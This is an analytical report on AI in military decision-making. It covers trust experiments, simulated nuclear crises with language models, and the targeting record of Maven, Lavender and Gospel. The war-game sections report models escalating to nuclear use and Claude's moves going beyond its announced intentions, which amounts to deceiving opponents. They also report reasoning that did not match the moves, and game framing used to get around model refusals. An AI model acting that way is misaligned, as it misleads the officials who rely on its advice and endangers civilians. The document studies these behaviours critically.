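*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes an Australian experiment that measured whether 81 trainee officers made right or wrong decisions. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 short video clips. In each clip a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone), and the trainee had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of a vision AI system, and others had no labels. One group of 54 saw clear video, and a separate group of 27 saw darker, blurred video.

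The labels made no statistically significant difference. The shares of correct decisions were:

| Video | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

(The report assigns these figures to only one of its two sets of clips, but they average out to its overall rates, so they probably cover both.)

With blurred video, the trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance. The experiment was too small to detect modest effects. If the clips were evenly divided, each figure for blurred video is based on about 108 decisions, so a difference of less than about 12 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. For clear video, the threshold is about 8 points. The experiment could have missed an effect of one extra mistake in every 20 decisions, which would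 matter a great deal in a war.

The object in the stranger's hand had a far bigger effect. In one set of clips, the camera had an unusual shape. The statistical model estimates that when the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the object was a rifle. If it was the camera, the chance was 32%, meaning about two-thirds of the trainees would have shot the person holding it.

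Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that with clear video, trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the camera result, but they make sense if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, the trainees were too quick to shoot, and nearly a third of their shots hit someone harmless.

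A correct label could have helped most in the clips where the stranger held a camera. However, the model uses the same label effect for every object, so its results cannot show whether labels helped in those clips.

Trainees mostly felt sure of themselves even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred video than with the clear one. An officer who feels sure has little reason to look for errors, either the machine's or their own. The trainees also thought the labels affected them more than the results suggest. With blurred video, 45% of answers about wrong labels described a negative effect on the decision, although wrong labels did not measurably change the outcome.

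In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer some reasons why the labels had so little effect. They had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. People also tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information, particularly when it comes from an unfamiliar technology. Both explanations suggest that the result would not apply to a system that soldiers had used for months and that had usually been right.

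### When there is nothing left to look at

Other experiments have found the opposite. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites work by Holbrook and colleagues as an example of over-trust in decisions to kill. According to the Houston Herald, participants saw eight aerial images in rapid succession, each for 650 milliseconds and marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, and then had to identify one. A robot agreed or disagreed with them in conversation. They had two chances to change their answer while the robot made remarks such as "I hope you are right".

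The Australian trainees could watch the stranger until they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory of an image and were advised by a talkative robot that seemed to have a better record of it. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Together, these results suggest that people rely on AI advice when they cannot check it themselves. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments differ in many other ways, including how much the robot talked.

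If it is right, the officer with the satellite picture is in a worse position than the Australian trainees, because the officer cannot see through the roof. Much of the advice that commanders will get from planning software is even harder to check by eye.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko studied a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw many of their future generals and admirals. In October 2023 the officers read descriptions of a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths, its contribution to the mission, and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in the technology in nine such cases, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0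 to 1. Because the features varied independently, averaging over the cases isolates the effect of each one.

Greater precision raised officers' average trust in AI from 0.59 at the moderate level to 0.62 at the substantial level and 0.70 at the maximum. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when it left humans some control and when international rules governed it. Lushenko concludes that officers weigh harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success rather than simply deferring to machines.

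The survey measured officers' attitudes, and they may act differently when given a real recommendation. Lushenko also told them how the technology had performed, including the number of civilian deaths, which a commander doesn't yet know when deciding whether to rely on a system. None of the nine features covered whether anyone could explain the AI's output, so the survey doesn't estimate how much explanations matter to officers compared with precision or human control.

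Other surveys of military personnel have produced similar results. Lushenko and Sparrow found in 2024 that US cadets distinguish between AI used on the battlefield and AI used in the war room. Miron and colleagues found in 2025 that senior British officers judge military AI by much the same features as their American counterparts.

### How far the results reach

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and no wrong answer killed anyone. Real stakes could make people more careful with a machine's advice, or so tired and frightened that they stop checking it. The participants also knew that researchers were watching. One of Schneier's readers asked whether this changed how the Israeli personnel behaved, given reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. The experimental result and the reports can both be true, because an officer may trust a human analyst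 more than a machine and still rush through the machine's list when a superior wants a hundred targets by morning. The experiments put people under little such pressure, apart from allowing only a few seconds for each aircraft.

The researchers varied whether the advice seemed to come from a machine or a person, how well tested it sounded, or how much information came with it, but they did not vary opacity itself. In the aircraft and Australian experiments, the researchers decided the advice in advance, with no working AI behind it. These are sound ways to study how people react to something they take for AI, but they cannot show whether people catch more errors when they, or their engineers, can understand the system.

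To test whether opacity affects how well people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers could give two groups the same recommendations with the same mistakes, one from a neural network and the other from a readable program whose rules the staff could inspect after each error. If both groups caught as many mistakes and predicted the next one equally well, opacity would matter less to the user than its critics believe. The group with the readable program might do no better in the first hour but much better after a month, once the staff had learned the program's weak points.

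The most serious limit of these experiments may be that the tasks were short, because trust builds up with use. The trainees made a dozen decisions and the cadets ten, and the cadets' adviser was wrong half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Defense One (2026) reports a January study from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgement. An officer who has approved 500 correct labels in a row may be less likely than a cadet in round ten to check the next one, even if it wrongly marks a school as a target.

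## Simulated crises with AI advisers

A government that asks an AI system how to respond to a blockade or a nuclear threat has hardly any past cases to check the advice against, so researchers have tested such advice in simulated crises. Language models play the national leaders in most of these studies, but in a few, people play the leaders and an AI advises them.

### Eight invented countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each run, one model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack). All five models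 escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. If the scores are added up, a country that opens peace talks 30 times and then launches one nuclear strike has a total of zero.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis with two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest, how aggressive the responses were depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked it to simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision.

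In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version of the eight-country game with a small model from the French company Mistral. They added fewer than 50 words telling the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation. The average score per country fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and the number of nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score to 3.33.

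Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They show that a user with no technical training can steer a small model. But ten games without a nuclear strike are compatible with a true rate of nuclear strikes of up to one game in four. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so an adviser that always gave in would have looked excellent.

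### Payne's nuclear crises

The most discussed recent study is by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. A turn went roughly like this:

1. Each model wrote an assessment of the situation, the opponent and itself.
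2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender (−95 on Payne's scale) through tactical nuclear use (450) and the threat of a strategic strike (850) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the options but not these numbers.
4. The program gave territory to the side that had chosen the higher action, in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game.

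At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic threats. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne adds that the models showed little horror at nuclear war, although their instructions reminded them of its effects.

All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the program, to imitate accidents, sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one. These accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly reports them as the models going further than their own reasoning called for.

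GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175, a nuclear signal, to 900, beyond a strategic threat. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. Even so, a ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it.

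### Why the models escalated

Payne's rules partly explain the result, because the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory and a model that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return. The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the models behaved very differently under them. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons even when it was losing, while Claude regularly escalated to strategic threats.

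In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game they ran with AI players at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear powers in a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms, and it used nuclear weapons. They suspect that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets. But they had only a few runs, and their players, unlike Payne's, wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference between the two designs mattered.

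Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training texts. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and much of their private doubt is missing from the training texts.

A ministry would need to know which explanation is right. It could fix a badly set objective by rewriting the question, but a bias from the training texts might require a different model. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in the same scenario, varying only the objectives and the type of move. This would be inexpensive and would do more to show which explanation is right than another tournament between companies' models.

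Simulations with other designs have had milder outcomes. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited. They most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, whereas Payne's games always produced a winner.

### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable such advice is. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 9,514 versions of these scenarios five times each, choosing from fixed options shown in random order.

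In the crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. When asked each question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat with probability $p$ each time it gets a certain question. The chance that an official who asks $n$ times sees that recommendation at least once is

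$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.2$, an official who asks once will probably not see it. The staff would have to ask 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeated asking is a practical way to learn how a model's advice varies, but only if the staff know in advance which question the crisis will raise.

Actual strikes made up less than 2% of the answers in this study but occurred in 95% of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole games, which had about 31 decisions each. Even a 2% chance of a strike per decision would produce one in nearly half of those games if the decisions were independent. A low rate on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a long crisis would pass without a strike.

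A model's behavior in one kind of scenario did not reliably predict its behavior in another. Gemini avoided escalation in crises more often than any other model, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising some countries than others, averaging 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

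### Small changes of wording

When models write their advice freely, it varies as well. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for advice to a president in a Taiwan Strait crisis, 20 times in each simulation. They scored each pair of answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated) and found that each model's advice varied in substance. They then set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most models, rewording could change the advice more than randomness had. A ministry that lowers the temperature will get more repeatable answers, but they may still depend on how its staff word the question.

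The language of the question can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The opponent could not retaliate, and a launch always won. Each model faced each version of the scenario 30 times. When the two sides held equal resources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs.

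In another version the country was already winning, so it had no need to launch. Sonnet still did so in 40% of English runs. Touchent then added a sentence telling the model which language to reason in:

| Language of the question | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, even though the question was already in English. Few officials would guess that such an instruction could matter. Five of the other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

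Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It was so restrained in Payne's games without deadlines that it lost, but it launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. In Jensen and colleagues' study, it chose nuclear options in less than a quarter of its crisis answers. A state could predict the model's advice only by testing it in a situation very similar to the one in which the state would seek that advice. All the models named here are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2, which may behave differently.

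### Whether the reasons matched the moves

The models Payne tested often misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. This shows that Claude deceived its opponents, but gives little evidence of whether it was candid in the private reasoning that an official would read.

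The models' private reasoning matched only some of their moves. Claude wrote that it would stop short of all-out war, and it always did. But it also wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and threatened a strategic strike in the same turn. GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was losing it the game, but stayed restrained. Before one defeat, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still predicted that none would come.

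Payne argues that the models' written reasoning probably informed their decisions, partly because each model had to write it first and then received it as input. That order is weak evidence, because research shows that written reasoning often omits the real cause of an answer. A better test would be to replace only a model's assessment with one from a calmer game and see whether its action changes.

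Touchent's results suggest that a model's written reasoning may affect its decisions. Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 runs when it used moral words in its English reasoning, compared with 11 of 17 when it did not. The words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasons and its decision together. The reasoning-language experiment is stronger evidence, because Touchent changed only the instruction and the decisions changed with it. But the instruction itself might have changed the decisions, regardless of what the model then wrote.

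### People with an AI at the table

A model's recommendation matters only if leaders act on it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, in which technology and regional experts worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and the reasons for its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The AI was one more source of advice that they had to learn to trust, and this took time.

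Participants also described ways an AI could gain influence without being given any decisions to make. One expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because junior analysts might hesitate to contradict it. The agency that built the system could also gain influence relative to other agencies, and the Defense Department has the most money to build one.

The experts also had trouble interpreting an opponent that used AI. After receiving intelligence that China had taken people out of its decisions, they could not tell whether its moves came from an AI or a person. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that leaders might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate move. They cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing by an AI-enabled weapon than for one involving only a human operator. A state could therefore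 lose some control of a crisis even if it used no AI itself.

The exercise is good evidence of the questions experienced people ask. It can't show that AI advice slows decisions, because no second group handled the same crisis without AI advice, and nobody had to act on a real recommendation. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) ran two committees side by side, one of people and one simulated by GPT-4, in a simulated crisis where a US destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces blocked its rescue. Because the study compared people with a model, it doesn't show how people use a model's advice.

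Organisers could test how AI advice affects decisions by giving many teams the same simulated crisis, some with sound AI advice, some with advice containing a planted error and some with none. They would record how long each team took and whether the teams given faulty advice caught the error. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for experimental war games on AI that supports decisions in nuclear crises.

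### Why anyone trusts a game

The models may treat these simulations as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The launch rates therefore describe how Sonnet plays a game, and an official who asked it directly might get no advice. But a military customer could word its questions as an exercise or buy a version that refuses less.

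No government is known to let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted by Jacobs, says it is uncertain how much AI advice already enters other military decisions. He expects planners to rely on it more when time is very short, the condition under which GPT-5.2's behavior changed most.

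Defenders of simulation argue that nobody can study these crises safely in any other way. No two states have fought a nuclear war, as Panda and Reddie note, so strategists have long studied it through games. In 1983 a US war game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, and the shock helped move American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Panda and Reddie accept games between AI models for studying the models, but doubt that researchers can learn much from them about how people would behave.

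This defence is convincing for games designed to find failures. One game in which a model turns from passive to ruthless near a deadline is enough to show that this can happen. Estimating how often it would happen in a real crisis is much harder, because there are no real cases to compare with. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, similarly recommends open-ended war games as stress tests for AI advisers but opposes using the games to inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One of Matlin's concerns is that a model may also decide what happens after each move. In the eight-country game, a model wrote each day's summary of the world, so an error there would have affected every later decision.

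Past crises can partly test a model, if it works through them instead of repeating what it has read. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

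## The record of AI targeting systems in war

Armed forces have used AI targeting systems in combat since 2017. The best documented are the US military's Maven Smart System and two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender. Combat records could show what officers do with an AI system's output when the targets are real, which a simulated crisis cannot, but nearly all of these records are secret. Most public information comes from people who sell these systems, command their use or campaign against them.

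### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven partly because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir later built the platform that most users see. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares the platform to "Google Earth for war". It shows a map with white dots that carry details such as what is at each location and whether it is friendly or hostile.

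CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how the platform works from public demonstrations, Manson's reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. A strike goes roughly like this:

1. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.
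2. Image classifiers, similar in kind to the one that labelled the building, box possible targets.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects each label.
4. A user moves a confirmed detection into the targeting process. In a demonstration that Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes, the Pentagon's AI chief did this with a few mouse clicks.
5. A program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
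6. The request goes to the chain of command for approval.
7. After the strike, staff check the damage and store their assessment.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program picked out an old tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The software can now automate most of what follows the approval. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports a Palantir representative's account of a strike in which the pilot only had to release the missile. A pilot in that position has little chance to notice an analyst's earlier mistake.

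According to CSIS, language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Military Times reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, Anthropic's model Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

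How much an officer can check depends on the step:

| What the officer sees | What the officer can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A box and a label | The picture, its date and other sensors | Why the network chose the label |
| A ranking of weapons | Distance, fuel and time for each | How the program weighs them, unless the supplier explains it |
| A language model's ranking of targets | The facts it cites | Whether those facts produced the ranking |
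| A draft legal justification | The stated facts and the law | Facts that the model left out |

The model's draft of the legal justification needs the most care because it looks like a reason for the strike, and a model can write a fluent draft even for a bad target. A lawyer reviewing the draft may check only the facts in it, whereas a lawyer writing the justification would have to find the facts.

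### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure on Maven's productivity comes from training exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed the system's users and developers and watched one exercise in June 2023. In the most advanced exercises, units fired live rounds at practice targets, which were not hidden among civilians. The figure is good evidence that the software saves labour, but it provides little evidence of how often the smaller cell would pick the wrong target in a war.

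Later accounts make stronger claims. The admiral who then ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the 20 people had outperformed the older cell, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that targeting became 100 times faster, but Probasco's comparison shows a hundredfold reduction in staff.

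Army leaders also described a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. To meet it, a cell of 20 people, with one person per decision, would have an average of 72 seconds for each.

In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson cautions that AI was not the only reason for the number. It must also have depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how many targets planners had already listed. Later totals differ. Democracy Now! reports the administration's figure of 11,000 on day 32, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 at one month.

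These counts don't measure what the strikes achieved. O'Connor wrote that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and there was no sign of a conclusive victory. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

### How often the software is right

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

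A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of error a targeting system makes. Suppose a picture shows ten tanks and ten tractors, and a system must mark the tanks. A system that marks two tanks and no tractors classifies 12 of the 20 vehicles correctly, or 60%. So does one that marks all ten tanks and eight tractors. The first system misses eight of the ten tanks, while the second relies on analysts to reject eight of the 18 vehicles it marks.

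Early versions had trouble with even simpler distinctions. Manson recounts that Microsoft at one point reduced its categories to "people" and "vehicles", although the aim had been to tell men, women and children apart. The software improved during the war in Ukraine. In one case, the Americans passed on the position of a suspected Russian missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later.

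A targeting system's confidence rating may be a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. An Air Force general said the errors came from training the program on the wrong data, Military Times reports.

### Maven in Somalia

Maven's backers also hoped that it would protect civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for signs of this in Somalia, using the records of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

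| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Deaths tripled mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes, though deaths per strike also rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153. This is weak evidence that each strike became more dangerous, because the difference could easily be chance.

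The comparison cannot show what would have happened without Maven, because the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that commanders be nearly certain of hitting the target and sparing civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. If these changes would have led to 100 deaths without Maven, for example, Maven could have saved 21 lives and Airwars would still have counted 79 deaths. The looser rules also applied during roughly the last eight months of the "before" period, so the two periods do not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones.

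The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia, so it is hard to tell who carried out a given strike. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The minimum figures in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 in only four years, so they probably include strikes with a weaker link to US forces.

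Official casualty figures are no more reliable. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in more than a decade, but its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019, according to The Intercept (2020).

The Pentagon could settle much of this by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but it keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence from Somalia gives little support to either the claim that Maven protects civilians or the claim that it increases civilian deaths.

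During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside. The commander could not have learned who was inside from knowing how the network recognised the vehicle.

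### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel targeting system marks buildings, and its Lavender system marks people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, although the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Sharma (2024) reviews these claims in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*. Sometimes the only human check was reportedly whether the target was a man. An intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval, a remark that Airwars also quotes.

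The army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics whom Sharma cites, say that an intelligence officer's assessment goes to a "target room", where lawyers, engineers and more senior officers decide whether to attack.

Later reporting disputes the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, write that the claim that people had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders accepted.

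The threshold strongly affects the share of mistakes. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people score above 0.95 and 30 of them are not militants. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 adds 2,000 people, of whom 400 are not militants. The share of mistakes rises from 3% to 14%, although the network has not changed. If commanders chose the lower threshold, they kept control of the decision and are responsible for the result.

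The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An officer could have spent 20 seconds on a name and passed it to a target room that took longer, or the target room could have described the rules while the officer described a week when nobody followed them. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does show that several of the alleged faults had nothing to do with opacity. People could have explained their reported choices to label some civil defence workers as Hamas members in the training data and, in the case of officers, to accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

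### Too many targets to check

Sharma blames opacity as well, but overwork explains more of the public record. On this view, people approve bad targets because they have too many to review, and they would do so even if they could read every rule in the program.

If $R$ reviewers each work $H$ minutes a day and $N$ targets arrive, the time for each target is

$$t=\frac{RH}{N}$$

Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts have 14,400 minutes a day between them, which allows about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and less than three at 5,000. Democracy Now! quotes Palantir's technology chief boasting that one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target.

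Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that humans keep the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Manson worries that the process behind that decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it, GZERO Media reports. Officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab mentioned shortened deadlines, old data and too much reliance on Maven, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

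Faster software could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a team with 100 hours for ten targets would spend 18 minutes analysing each one. If software took over all the gathering, the team could spend ten hours analysing each target. It could also take on more targets, but with more than 333, each would get less than the original 18 minutes.

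So far, the Pentagon seems to have used the effort saved by AI more to increase the number of targets than to take more care with each one. Military Times reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

Opacity still adds to officers' workload, because those who get no reasons for a recommendation have to work out for themselves what to check. An experiment could separate the effects of opacity and time pressure by giving some reviewers two minutes per target and others twenty, and giving half of each group the main facts behind the recommendation. If the extra time reduced errors far more than the facts did, an army worried about errors should hire more reviewers or slow down before it spends money on explanations.

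### Restraint that came from lack of capacity

Even perfect checking would leave another problem, according to an argument by Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but it never obliges an army to hit every lawful target.
2. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, partly from choice and partly because they could not find or attack them all.
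3. AI removes much of the second limit by producing lawful targets faster.
4. Destruction can therefore grow enormously without anyone breaking the law.

To illustrate, they imagine a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The AI system would find 18,250 in a year, about 180 times as many. These figures are hypothetical, and Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical.

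An AI targeting system could make each strike more precise and still increase the total harm. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but an army carried out five times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would be 2.5 times as high. Palantir's claims about precision and its critics' claims about destruction could then both be true.

The third step is the weak point, because finding targets is only one limit on destruction. An army also needs bombs, aircraft and political support. Armies have destroyed whole cities without AI by aiming at areas instead of individual targets. Shereshevsky accepts that nobody knows whether a bitter urban war would be much less destructive without these systems. One test would be whether armies with AI run out of targets or munitions first. If munitions run out first, faster targeting changes which places an army hits more than how many.

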